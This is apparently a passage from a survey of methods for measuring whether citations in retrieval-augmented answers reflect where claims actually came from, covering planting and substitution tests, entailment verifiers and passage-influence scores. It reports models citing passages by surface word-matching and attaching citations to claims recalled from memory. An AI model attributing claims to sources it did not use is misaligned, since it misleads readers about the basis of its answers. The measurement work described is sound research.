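- On QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers, the rate was 9.1% (29 of 319).
- On HAGRID, a set of information-seeking questions, it was 14.8% (64 of 433).
- On RAGTruth, which uses web text and produces longer answers, it was 2.9% (25 of 864).

All four rates are clearly above zero. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether the web text or the longer answers explain the low rate on RAGTruth, and they advise against quoting a rate from one dataset as a property of a model. They describe the results on the other three datasets, which draw on Wikipedia, as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. This fits two of the three, but QAMPARI's rate is closer to one in eleven. Like the 57%, the one-in-seven figure was measured with planted claims, so it is not the share of ordinary citations that are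 unfaithful.

The two studies agree fairly well on random passages, where the rates on Natural Questions were 12% for Command-R+ and 10.8% for Qwen. They differ greatly on relevant but uncited passages, where the rates were 57% for Command-R+ and 14.0% for Qwen. The limit of one citation per sentence probably explains part of the gap, since Command-R+ could add a citation to the altered document without removing another. The models, the planted spans and the rules for excluding cases also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that Command-R+ is four times worse. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

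### Agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They used three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained all three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher reward. Because the agents started from the same weights, any difference from the base model must come from the later training.

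The agents' training rewards depend mostly on the final answer. *ReSearch* (2025) rewards overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, along with correct formatting. *R-Search* (2025) also scores the agent's evidence. A separate model, which stays fixed during training, tries to answer the question from that evidence, and the agent gets a higher reward if the model's answer is right. This encourages the agent to collect useful evidence, but neither paper's reward depends on which passage the agent cites for a sentence. An agent could find the right passage, answer correctly and cite the wrong passage without losing any reward.

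All four models received the same five passages and the same prompt, and the agents could not search for themselves. The table gives the attributable rates for retrieved but uncited passages.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
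| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did better than the base model on some datasets and worse on others, but none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 percentage points. That difference was no longer significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in random passages or counted a citation anywhere in the answer, so it is weak evidence that R-Search's training made its citations worse.

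The absence of an improvement is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, which on Natural Questions would have required an agent to halve the base model's rate. Search-R1's 95% confidence interval on that dataset runs from 6.9 points better than the base model to 4.2 points worse, so the training could have removed nearly half of the problem or made it noticeably worse. RAGTruth's larger sample allowed finer comparisons, but a 7-point improvement was impossible there because the base rate was only 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the design could miss shifts of a couple of points, yet they also write that this training teaches a model nothing about citing honestly. The data show only that it did not produce a large improvement under these conditions.

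Those conditions were unusual for the agents, which had learned to search in several steps and to answer in their own format. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions and 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 30% and 37% for the base model. Khan and Bhuyan also discarded every answer that broke the citation format, so the rates for different models come from somewhat different sets of questions. An agent that chooses its own passages might also cite them differently. The agents had extra training on retrieval data as well as a new reward, and the comparison can't separate the two effects without another model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

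### What a moved citation shows

Planting four words in a cartoon's plot summary was enough to move a citation there from an article about Heath Ledger. So these models choose citations by surface wording at least some of the time. Van Dort and Heuss found signs of a similar shortcut inside another model, whose citations depended heavily on matching names between the question and the document. Calling the moved citations post-rationalised also assumes that the altered passage does not support the claim and that the model did not use that passage.

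The planted words may give the claim some support. If an experimenter adds "collapsed that November" to a passage about the tolls on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, the passage now supports the claim about the date, whereas the same words in the text of Nixon's speech would support nothing about the bridge. In both studies, models cited relevant passages more often than random ones. Partial support could explain this, although a model might also prefer to cite passages on the right topic. Khan and Bhuyan raise the related objection that a model citing a passage with the claim's words could be following instructions, because their prompt told it to answer using only the passages. They did not check by hand how many of the moved citations fit this description.

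Partial support is a better defence of Command-R+ than of Qwen. Command-R+ could cite everything that seemed relevant, but Qwen had to choose one passage, and in the Ledger example it switched from a passage that fully supported the answer to one that ended in half a sentence. The position of the planted words could also matter, since both studies always put them at the end. Planting a denial, such as "It is not true that the bridge collapsed that November", would help separate the effect of wording from that of support. If the citation moved to that passage, partial support couldn't be the reason.

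Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered documents were sufficient on their own. In the cases where Command-R+ had cited an altered document, they ran the model again with only that document in the input. When the document was relevant but originally uncited, the model produced the original span in 57 of 273 cases. It did so in 100 cases when given one of the originally cited documents instead, and in 111 when given all of them. Wallat and colleagues conclude that most of the altered documents did not contain the claim. That is probably right, but the check is imprecise, since the model failed to reproduce the span in most cases even with its original sources.

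The result also casts doubt on the idea that the answers came from memory. A model that had the claim in its weights should often have produced it whichever document it received. Yet when given only the altered document, Command-R+ produced the span about a fifth of the time, and the planted words may account for some of those cases. The model may not have used its memory because its prompt told it to use the documents, or it may have given the same answer in different words. Either way, these runs provide little evidence that it had originally answered from memory.

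The moved citation alone can't show where the claim came from, because choosing a citation and producing a claim can be separate processes. The table applies this to the November date in the bridge answer. In this hypothetical case, the model originally cited passage 1, and an experimenter then plants the date's wording in an irrelevant passage.

| How the model got the date | How it chooses citations | Was the original citation process-faithful? | Does the citation move? |
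|---|---|---|---|
| Read it in passage 1 | By checking for support | Yes | No |
| Read it in passage 1 | By matching words | Yes, by luck | Yes |
| Recalled it | By checking for support | No | No |
| Recalled it | By matching words | No | Yes |

The citation moves whenever the model matches words, wherever it got the date. A model that recalls every answer but checks carefully for support gets a perfect result on this test because its citations never move, even though they are all post-rationalised. The test

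also gives a very bad result to a model that reads every answer in the right passage but places its citations by matching words, even though its original citations correctly identify its sources.

The moved citation may also be accurate for the second run. The planted words are in the input while the model writes its new answer, so they could help produce it. If Qwen took the phrase "Heath Ledger plays the" from the end of the cartoon summary, citing the summary was partly accurate. An unchanged answer doesn't rule this out, because the model can produce the same sentence in more than one way. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not change which parts of the input the model attends to or bases its answer on, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language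 Explanations* makes the same objection to tests that edit a model's input and compare its outputs.

The planting test is therefore more useful for finding unreliable citations than for tracing where answers came from. If four stray words change which passages a model cites, its developer has good reason to distrust the model's choice of sources, especially when several retrieved passages share names and phrases. To find out whether the model took a claim from the passages, the developer has to change the claim's content, as Abbas and colleagues did when they replaced facts in the passages with false ones.

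## Changing a fact in the retrieved passages

To find out whether a model took a date from a passage, an experimenter can change the date and ask the question again. This is a substitution test. An early version comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In one of their examples, a passage gives Germany as the country on which the United States declared war in 1917. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany". They summarised such results with a memorisation ratio,

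$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model kept the original answer and $p_s$ is how often it adopted the substitute. Abbas and colleagues adapted the test to answers with citations.

### The test applied to the bridge

Their version has five steps:

1. The model answers a question from the retrieved passages and cites them.
2. Software looks for a number or a year that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips any value that is also in the question, because the model could read it there.
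3. The software replaces that value with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.
5. The software checks which of the two values the new answer contains.

The software edits only numbers, so it would change the year the bridge collapsed but not the month. If it replaced 1940 with 1967, Passage 1 would read "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in June 1967 and collapsed that November." The opening month was already wrong before the edit (June instead of July). The table shows how the test would label four possible answers.

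| New answer | Label |
|---|---|
| It collapsed in November 1967 [1] | Passage-based |
| It collapsed in November 1940 [1] | Memory-based |
| It collapsed in a strong wind [2] | Undetermined |
| Passage 1 dates the collapse to 1967, but it happened in 1940 [1] | Undetermined at first, later passage-based |

The second answer must draw on parametric memory, because 1940 no longer appears in the model's input. The test works only if the software changes every copy of the date. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that editing only some of the passages biased a model towards the original answer. When every passage was edited, the model still kept 2% to 15% of its original answers.

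### How often the models kept the original value

Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and one size of Llama 3.1. Each model answered 800 ASQA questions using five retrieved passages and ALCE's standard prompt, with two worked examples of cited answers. Between 542 and 613 of each model's answers contained a value that the software could edit. After discarding the undetermined cases, the researchers calculated the share of answers that kept the original value, which was 35 of 426 (8.2%) for Qwen 7B.

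| Model | Kept the original value | Rate (95% interval) | Memory-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% (0.6–2.6) | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% (4.5–9.3) | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen 3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% (6.1–11.2) | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen 7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% (6.0–11.2) | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen 14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% (10.4–16.9) | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% (12.6–19.4) | 66 of 70 |

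The four larger models cited passages for 89% to 100% of their memory-based claims, about as often as for their passage-based claims. A reader therefore can't use a missing citation to spot an answer from memory. The two smallest models often left out citations for both kinds of claim.

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with model size, but most of the evidence comes from the smallest and largest models. The intervals for the 3B, 7B and 14B models overlap. Longpre and colleagues saw a steeper rise in older models they had trained to answer questions. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

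A model can have a low rate because it uses the passages instead of an answer it could recall, or because it has no answer to recall. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the memorisation ratio can't distinguish these cases. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) asked models for facts without providing any passages, and small models rarely or never produced the right answer for some kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. The 1.2% for Qwen 0.5B may therefore mostly reflect how few of the facts it can recall.

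As mentioned earlier, Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen 7B could produce 220 of 425 values without any passages. It kept the original value in 13.2% of those cases, compared with 2.9% of the other 205. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two:

$$\frac{220}{425}\times 0.132 + \frac{205}{425}\times 0.029 \approx 0.082.$$

A model with more factual knowledge would have a larger first term, so its overall rate would be higher even if it relied on passages just as much. This could explain at least part of the trend with model size, but the paper reports the split only for Qwen 7B.

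Larger models may also be better at noticing that someone has altered a passage. Suppose passage 1 also said that a replacement bridge opened in 1950. After the edit, the replacement would open 17 years before the first bridge fell, and a careful reader would suspect a mistake. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, compared such edits with false passages that ChatGPT wrote from scratch. The models often resisted the edited passages, larger models more so, but they usually accepted the coherent false ones. On a set of questions about people and things, when every passage was false but coherent, Llama 2 7B kept its own answer 2.6% of the time and Llama 2 70B 3.0%. The models in that study chose from a list of answers, so its rates aren't directly comparable with those for Qwen. Still, part of the rise in the Qwen family could come from larger models noticing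 inconsistencies that the edits introduced.

### The distance of the false date

The rates in the table come from tests in which the false year was 18 to 40 years from the true one. Abbas and colleagues repeated the test on two models, using false years that were closer and further away.

| Distance from the true year | Bridge example | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 1943 | 4.6% | 8.5% |
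| 18 to 40 years | 1967 | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 1790 | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The questions and models are the same in every row, so the differences come from how believable the false date is. Nobody had built a suspension bridge of that kind in 1790, so it is reasonable for a model to reject that date. Abbas and colleagues concede that their rate is better described as "resistance to contradicting evidence" than as a measure of origin, and that the false dates nearest the true one come closest to measuring origin. For Qwen 7B, 4.6% is therefore a better estimate than 8.2%.

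*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found the same effect of distance in stronger models. One of its questions was when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee. The correct year is 1976, but GPT-4o answered 1975 without a document. It switched to 1965 when a document gave that year, but still answered 1975 when the document gave 1899 or 2053.

The same study suggests that the rate can exceed 15.7% in larger models. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o kept its answer 33% of the time and Claude Opus 59%. Some edits were absurd, such as multiplying a drug dose by ten, which pushes these figures up. Both models date from 2024, so a developer who needs a rate for a current model would have to measure it.

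Qwen 7B's rate also rose with the number of worked examples of cited answers in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples lead the model to cite more readily, so it has more citable claims to get wrong. That explains a larger number of memory-based claims, but not a larger share of the total. Varying the number of passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

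### Dates left in the titles

When Abbas and colleagues first ran the test, the software changed the bodies of the passages but not the titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text. Passage 1 would have the same problem if its title were "Tacoma Narrows Bridge (1940)". A model that answered "1940" could have read the date in the title, but the test would label the answer memory-based.

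Human reviewers found the mistake when they checked 97 answers. They disagreed with the software on 18, and 15 of those disagreements came from dates in titles. Depending on the model and dataset, the true value still appeared in a title or the question for 31% to 95% of the answers that the software had called memory-based.

Correcting this roughly halved the ASQA rate for the Qwen models, from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen 1.5B and from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen 7B, and cut it by about 30% for Llama 8B, from 22.3% to 15.7%. Qwen 7B's rate dropped more on two other datasets, from 14.7% to 4.5% on ELI5 and from 16.2% to 2.4% on QAMPARI, but the corrected figures are based on only four memory-based claims for ELI5 and three for QAMPARI. Before the correction, all five rates were between 12% and 22%, so the result had looked stable across datasets.

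Indirect clues to the original value may remain, because the software looks only for its exact digits. For example, it would not change a sentence saying that 1990 was the fiftieth anniversary of the collapse, from which a model could work out the original year. The software also makes simple matching errors, such as finding "1982" inside "1982-83", but these have little effect. Counting only values of at least three digits lowers Qwen 7B's rate from 8.2% to 8.0%.

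### Answers that dispute the passages

Qwen 14B often repeated the false value but added the true one and a warning that the source seemed wrong, as in the last answer in the table of labels. The test had not allowed for such answers. Abbas and colleagues counted 140 of them from Qwen 14B, about a quarter of its records, compared with five from Llama 8B, one from Qwen 7B and none from the smaller Qwen models.

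They wrote their list of objecting phrases after reading Qwen 14B's outputs, so the list might miss objections that other models worded differently. Another count avoids this problem. Among the answers that the software could not classify, 58% of Qwen 14B's contained both values, compared with 16% of Qwen 7B's. Qwen 14B also objected to false years that were possible. It did so in 43 cases when the false year was only two to five years from the true one, compared with 193 cases at the largest distance.

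In the published rates, these answers count as passage-based because they contain the false value. Other ways of classifying them are defensible and greatly change the result for one model.

| Treatment of answers that object | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Passage-based (as published) | 13.3% | 15.7% |
| Left out | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| Memory-based | 46.7% | 16.8% |

Abbas and colleagues report that Llama 8B has a higher rate than any Qwen model, including one nearly twice its size, and conclude that model family matters at least as much as size. Family clearly matters, since Llama's rate is about double that of Qwen 7B under any of these treatments. But if we leave out the objecting answers, Qwen 14B has the highest rate of the six models. The effect of size therefore depends on how we count answers that draw on both sources.

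A separate label would better describe answers that give both dates. An answer that repeats 1967 from passage 1 and then gives 1940 as the year the bridge fell draws on both the passage and parametric memory. Because it shows the reader the conflict, it is more process-faithful than an answer that gives either date with only a citation.

The disagreement between the software and human reviewers has the same cause. After the titles were fixed, three graduate students judged 120 of Qwen 14B's answers without seeing the software's labels. They reached a majority verdict on 116 answers, and it matched the software's label on 82.8% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. Pairs of reviewers agreed slightly less often, on 75% to 81% of answers. In 18 of the 20 mismatches, the reviewers thought the answer came from memory, while the software attributed it to the passages. Of those 18 answers, 15 followed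 the passage while objecting to it. The software's labels may be more reliable for models that rarely object, but nobody has checked those labels against human judgments.

In 19% to 24% of the records, the answer contains neither the true value nor the false one and is counted as undetermined. If models tend to leave out a date when their memory conflicts with the passage, the test discards some of the most important cases.

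### AUROC and the entailment verifiers

The substitution test requires a second answer to every question, so Abbas and colleagues checked whether a support score could identify memory-based claims with less computation. A low score should help if these claims have less support in the passages.

To measure this they used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of memory-based claims that a detector catches against the share of passage-based claims that it wrongly flags, as the cutoff varies. The area is the ranking probability described earlier, which here means the probability that a random memory-based claim has a lower support score than a random passage-based one, with ties counting as half. For memory-based claims with scores $m_1, \dots, m_k$ and passage-based claims with scores $p_1, \dots, p_l$,

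$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{kl}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\left(\mathbf{1}[m_i < p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[m_i = p_j]\right).$$

Suppose two memory-based claims score 0.2 and 0.6, and three passage-based claims score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If each memory-based claim is paired with each passage-based claim, the memory-based claim scores lower in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. It would be 1 if the memory-based claim scored lower in all six.

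AUROC doesn't depend on how common each kind of claim is. A detector that catches 80% of memory-based claims and wrongly flags 20% of passage-based claims would have an AUROC of 0.8. If 82 of every 1,000 claims come from memory, as the 8.2% for Qwen 7B suggests, it would flag about 66 of them and 184 passage-based claims, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

The entailment verifiers did far worse than that. The main one, a DeBERTa model, compared each claim with every retrieved passage and kept the highest score. Its AUROC was near 0.5 for all six models, and three other verifiers did no better. Across the 24 combinations of verifier and model, AUROC ranged from 0.415 to 0.650, with a mean of 0.532. The highest came from Qwen 0.5B, which had only six memory-based claims. Checking only the cited passage gave an AUROC of 0.532 for Qwen 7B, with a 95% interval from 0.415 to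 0.646. These results rule out a strong signal, though the samples are too small to rule out a weak one.

### Two explanations for the chance result

Abbas and colleagues call the cause structural. A model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes any check for support. This argument holds for ordinary passages, as the earlier example of two models that write the same text showed.

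But it can't explain their result, because they ran the verifiers on edited passages. Once passage 1 is edited to read 1967, a model that answers 1940 from memory has no agreeing passage to cite. For Qwen 7B, the cited passage contained the claim's value in none of the 35 memory-based cases, compared with 96.5% of the passage-based claims that had a citation. The verifier's input included the contradiction, yet its average support score was higher for the memory-based claims (0.329) than for the passage-based ones (0.214).

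A program that only checked whether the claim's number appeared in the cited passage would have separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.98, ranking 96.5% of the pairs correctly and tying on the rest. This result would be an artefact of the experiment, because the software had removed the original values from the passages. On the unedited passages, which contain the model's value by design, the same program would pass nearly every claim, so its results could not be used to tell where a claim came from.

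The chance result is therefore a fault of these particular verifiers, but the limit on support scores in ordinary use would remain even if every verifier had caught the altered dates.

Entailment models have long had trouble with numbers. *EQUATE* (2019) took pairs of news sentences in which one entailed the other and changed a quantity to create a contradiction. An early GPT model's accuracy fell from 72% to 51%. *LoNLI* (2021) found that numbers and time were among the harder topics for several models. DeBERTa could count but failed to detect when a sentence gave the wrong count. Training data may be part of the cause. According to *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), most examples in the development set of MultiNLI, a standard collection for these models, don't involve quantities.

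Another problem is that passage-based claims scored only 0.214 on average, even though the cited passage nearly always contained the right number. The verifier must have judged most of these claims unsupported. Some of the sentences probably included other details that the passage lacked. A language-model judge might well do better at both tasks, but Abbas and colleagues tested only entailment models of this kind.

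### Claims and situations that the test leaves out

The software could edit a value in roughly 70% of the ASQA answers, but in only 16.5% of the ELI5 answers and 21.8% of the QAMPARI answers. ELI5's long explanations and QAMPARI's lists of names contain fewer dates and numbers. In the bridge answer, the software could change the year and the wind speed, but it can't test the claim that flutter tore the deck apart. Many claims in retrieval-augmented explanations also concern causes and reasons, so the software can't test them either.

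How often models follow a changed number may not show how often they follow changes to other claims. When Longpre and colleagues replaced answers in the passages with answers of a different type, such as a person's name in place of a date, models kept the original answer more often if it was a date or a number than if it was a name or a place.

The more serious gap concerns passages that agree with the model's memory, as they usually do when retrieval works. The test creates a conflict between the two and records which source the answer follows. Qwen 7B might take 1940 from the original passage 1, then reject 1967 in the edited one because it contradicts the model's memory. The test would classify the claim as memory-based, although the date originally came from the passage. The test could also make the opposite error if a model produces 1940 from memory when nothing contradicts it, but adopts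 1967 from the edited passage. Wu and colleagues found that models were more likely to adopt a document's value when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer. A model's response to a conflict therefore depends on its confidence, and may be a poor guide to which source it uses when the two agree.

A passage-based label also doesn't show that the model cited the right passage. If two passages give the year of the collapse, the software changes both, so the model could take 1967 from one and cite the other. The citation would look correct because both passages contain the date. Finding out which passage affected the answer requires changing or removing them one at a time.

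## Measuring how much each passage influenced the output

Removing passages one at a time shows whether the answer depended on each of them. Checking whether a new answer contains the same claim gives only a yes or no, so many methods compute an influence score by keeping the original answer and measuring how much its probability changes when passages are removed.

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define this quantity as follows. Let $x$ be the question, $A$ the retrieved passages and $y$ the answer that the model wrote with all of them. For any subset $S$ of the passages,

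$$v(S) = \log P(y \mid x, S) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, S, y_{<t}).$$

At each step, the model receives the original answer up to that point, even if it would have written something else from the smaller set of passages. The model therefore doesn't have to generate new text. The sum can also cover a single claim instead of the whole answer.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The leave-one-out score of a passage $a_j$ is the drop in $v$ when that passage alone is missing:

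$$\text{LOO}(a_j) = v(A) - v(A \setminus \{a_j\}).$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose someone adds the passages to the prompt one by one in a random order and records how much $v$ changes when $a_j$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\text{Sh}(a_j) = \sum_{S \subseteq A \setminus \{a_j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|A|-|S|-1)!}{|A|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{a_j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

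The two scores differ most when passages repeat each other. Suppose the retriever returns a third passage about the bridge, which also dates the collapse to November. Passage 2 gives no date, so the example leaves it out. The model gives "November" a probability of 0.60 with no passages, and 0.95 with passage 1, passage 3 or both. (The example uses probabilities instead of their logarithms to keep the arithmetic simple.)

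Removing passage 1 doesn't change the probability because passage 3 is still there, so passage 1 has a leave-one-out score of 0. Passage 3 also scores 0, yet removing both lowers the probability by 0.35. The Shapley value averages a passage's effect over every order in which the passages can be added. Whichever of the two is added first raises the probability by 0.35, and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets 0.175, and the two values add up to the full 0.35.

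Neither score accounts for the remaining 0.60, which is the probability the model gives "November" from the question and its weights alone. The scores also can't show where the date in this answer came from. The model could have read it in passage 1, read it in passage 3 or recalled it, and the four probabilities could be the same in each case.

### Passages that repeat each other and passages that need each other

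Nematov and colleagues invented documents about fictional places to study how passages interact. One question is about the weather in the capital of Suvsambil. One document names Savrak as the capital, and another describes the weather in Savrak as sunny, so the model needs both to answer.

"Sunny" is an easy guess, so suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.60 with neither passage or only one of them, and 0.95 with both. The Shapley values are again 0.175 each, even though removing either passage now undoes the whole increase, while removing one made no difference in the November date example.

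Two further scores tell these cases apart. For a set of passages $E$, necessity measures what the answer loses without $E$, and sufficiency compares $E$ alone with the full set:

$$\text{nec}(E) = v(A) - v(A \setminus E), \qquad \text{suf}(E) = v(E) - v(A).$$

A sufficiency of 0 means that the answer is as probable given $E$ alone as given all the passages. For a single passage, necessity equals the leave-one-out score.

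| Score | Two passages that both say November | Two passages needed to work out "sunny" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Necessity of one | 0 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency of one | 0 | −0.35 |
| Necessity of both | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A citation to one passage is enough for the November date. For the weather, it would leave out half of the evidence.

Nematov and colleagues write that their setting generally violates the Shapley value's assumptions because $v$ is not additive, meaning that the effect of two passages together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. This seems to confuse two kinds of additivity. The Shapley axiom is about adding two payoff functions, and it holds whether or not the passages interact. The practical problem, shown in the table, is that one number per passage can't represent an interaction.

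### ContextCite and its two tests

An exact Shapley calculation needs $v$ for every subset, which means 1,024 evaluations for ten passages. ContextCite, a method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs far fewer. It draws $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, measures $v$ for each, and fits a linear model that predicts $v$ from which passages are present:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(v(S_i) - b - \sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}[a_j \in S_i]\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

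The weight $w_j$ is the influence score of passage $a_j$. The last term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, which makes the model sparse. Sparsity suits answers that depend on only a few of the retrieved passages.

Fitting the linear model without a penalty to all four subsets of the November example gives each passage a weight of 0.175, the same as its Shapley value, and a baseline $b$ of about 0.69. The model predicts a probability of 0.69 with no passages, 0.86 with one and 1.04 with both. The last value is impossible for a probability. It occurs because the model adds the same weight for a passage whether or not the other is present, so it can't represent a second passage that adds nothing.

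Two tests check such scores against the model's behaviour. One removes the $k$ highest-scoring passages, $T_k$, and measures the drop in log-probability:

$$\text{drop}_k = v(A) - v(A \setminus T_k).$$

A larger drop means that the score found passages the answer depends on. The other test, the linear datamodeling score, checks predictions over many subsets. It takes new random subsets $S'_1, \dots, S'_r$, predicts $\hat{v}(S') = b + \sum_{a_j \in S'} w_j$ for each, and calculates the rank correlation with the real values:

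$$\text{LDS} = \rho\bigl(\{\hat{v}(S'_i)\}_{i=1}^{r},\, \{v(S'_i)\}_{i=1}^{r}\bigr).$$

In the November example, removing either passage alone causes no drop, while removing both causes a drop of 0.35. The linear model's rank correlation across the four subsets is 0.82. Leave-one-out scores predict the same value for every subset, so their rank correlation is undefined.

Nematov and colleagues ran a stricter version of the drop test. For 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with ten documents, they tried every set of $k$ documents to find the one whose removal lowered $v$ most. They calculated what share of that set each method had ranked in its top $k$. For pairs of documents, ContextCite with 64 random removals scored between 0.74 and 0.80 on three small models. Exact Shapley values did about as well, at 0.73 to 0.80, and leave-one-out scored between 0.57 and 0.62. For sets of five,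 leave-one-out scored about 0.60, slightly better than the 0.50 expected from a random choice.

ContextCite is therefore good at predicting how removing text affects the output. Neither test checks whether a high-scoring passage was the source of a claim.

### Three scores in ProvenAI

*ProvenAI* reports separate scores for answers, citations and influence. It tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining information from several Wikipedia articles. The model answered 53.5% of the questions correctly. Its citation score was 71.6%, which is the average F1 between the titles it cited and the titles the benchmark lists as supporting evidence. The citation score doesn't measure whether a cited passage supports the sentence it follows.

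The software had no access to token probabilities, so *ProvenAI* estimates influence by generating a new answer without each document and comparing the text. Let $Y$ be the set of words in the original answer and $C$ the set of documents it cites, with $Y_{-j}$ and $C_{-j}$ for the answer generated without document $j$. The score is

$$\phi_j = 0.8\left(1 - \frac{|Y \cap Y_{-j}|}{|Y \cup Y_{-j}|}\right) + 0.2\left(1 - \frac{|C \cap C_{-j}|}{|C \cup C_{-j}|}\right).$$

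Measuring influence with ten documents requires generating eleven answers per question. The full evaluation skipped this step to save time, so its reported influence score of 0.0000 is a placeholder. The only evidence about influence comes from one question, which asks whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality.

The model answered correctly and cited both expected articles. *ProvenAI* labelled one as used and the other as a "hallucinated citation", because removing it changed the answer too little. It also labelled seven uncited documents as influential.

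These labels deserve little weight. The ten influence scores averaged 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so no document can have scored below about 0.65. Removing the citation labeled as hallucinated must therefore have changed much of the text. It got that label because the cutoff depends on the median score for that question. The score also counts changes in wording that don't affect the meaning, such as replacing "Yes, both were American" with "They shared US nationality", which has no words in common with it. Checking whether the model still answered yes would have been more informative.

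### Influence through earlier sentences

Scoring an answer with its earlier text fixed can hide a passage's influence. Suppose the bridge answer continues, "It therefore stood for less than a year." The model can work this out from the two months given in its own first sentence, so removing passage 1 may barely change the probability of the new sentence, even though both months came from that passage.

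Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this problem with a method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). It starts from any method that scores the direct influence of each piece of earlier text on the next one. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. If $g_{t,i}$ is the scaled influence of item $i$ on generated sentence $t$, the total influence of a prompt sentence $p$ is

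$$c_t(p) = g_{t,p} + \sum_{i} g_{t,i}\,c_i(p),$$

where $i$ runs over the sentences that the model generated before $t$.

For example, suppose the first sentence of the bridge answer gets 0.9 of its influence from passage 1 and 0.1 from passage 2. The sentence about how long the bridge stood gets 0.7 from that first sentence, 0.2 directly from passage 1 and 0.1 directly from passage 2. Passage 1's total influence on the later sentence is $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.83$, and passage 2 has the other 0.17. A method that counted only direct influence would attribute two thirds of the influence to passage 1.

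Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models listed facts from the prompt, solved arithmetic word problems and answered questions that take several steps of reasoning. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their attribution scores and tracked how quickly the original output became less probable. CAGE beat the corresponding direct-influence method in all 80 comparisons in the main results. The average improvement was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two tasks.

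The abstract reports average gains of up to 40% in faithfulness, but that figure comes from a different test, called attribution coverage. Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." throughout the arithmetic problems and checked whether the influence was spread fairly evenly over the genuine sentences. An attribution score gets higher coverage for picking out the sentences that a solver should use, so it would lose coverage if it correctly showed that the model had ignored one of them. The removal results are better evidence of faithfulness, and they show a smaller gain.

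CAGE also doesn't account for parametric memory. The shares it assigns to parts of the prompt always add up to 1, so even a date that the model recalled from memory would count as coming entirely from the prompt. CAGE can therefore help compare the influence of two passages, but it can't show that a claim came from neither. Walker and Ewetz describe it as a simplified way to trace influence, not as a direct account of the model's internal computation.

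### gSMILE and factual accuracy

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) report in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* that models with higher factual accuracy also get better attributions, and they suggest using attribution quality as a proxy for a model's overall reliability. If true, this would connect influence scores to factual precision.

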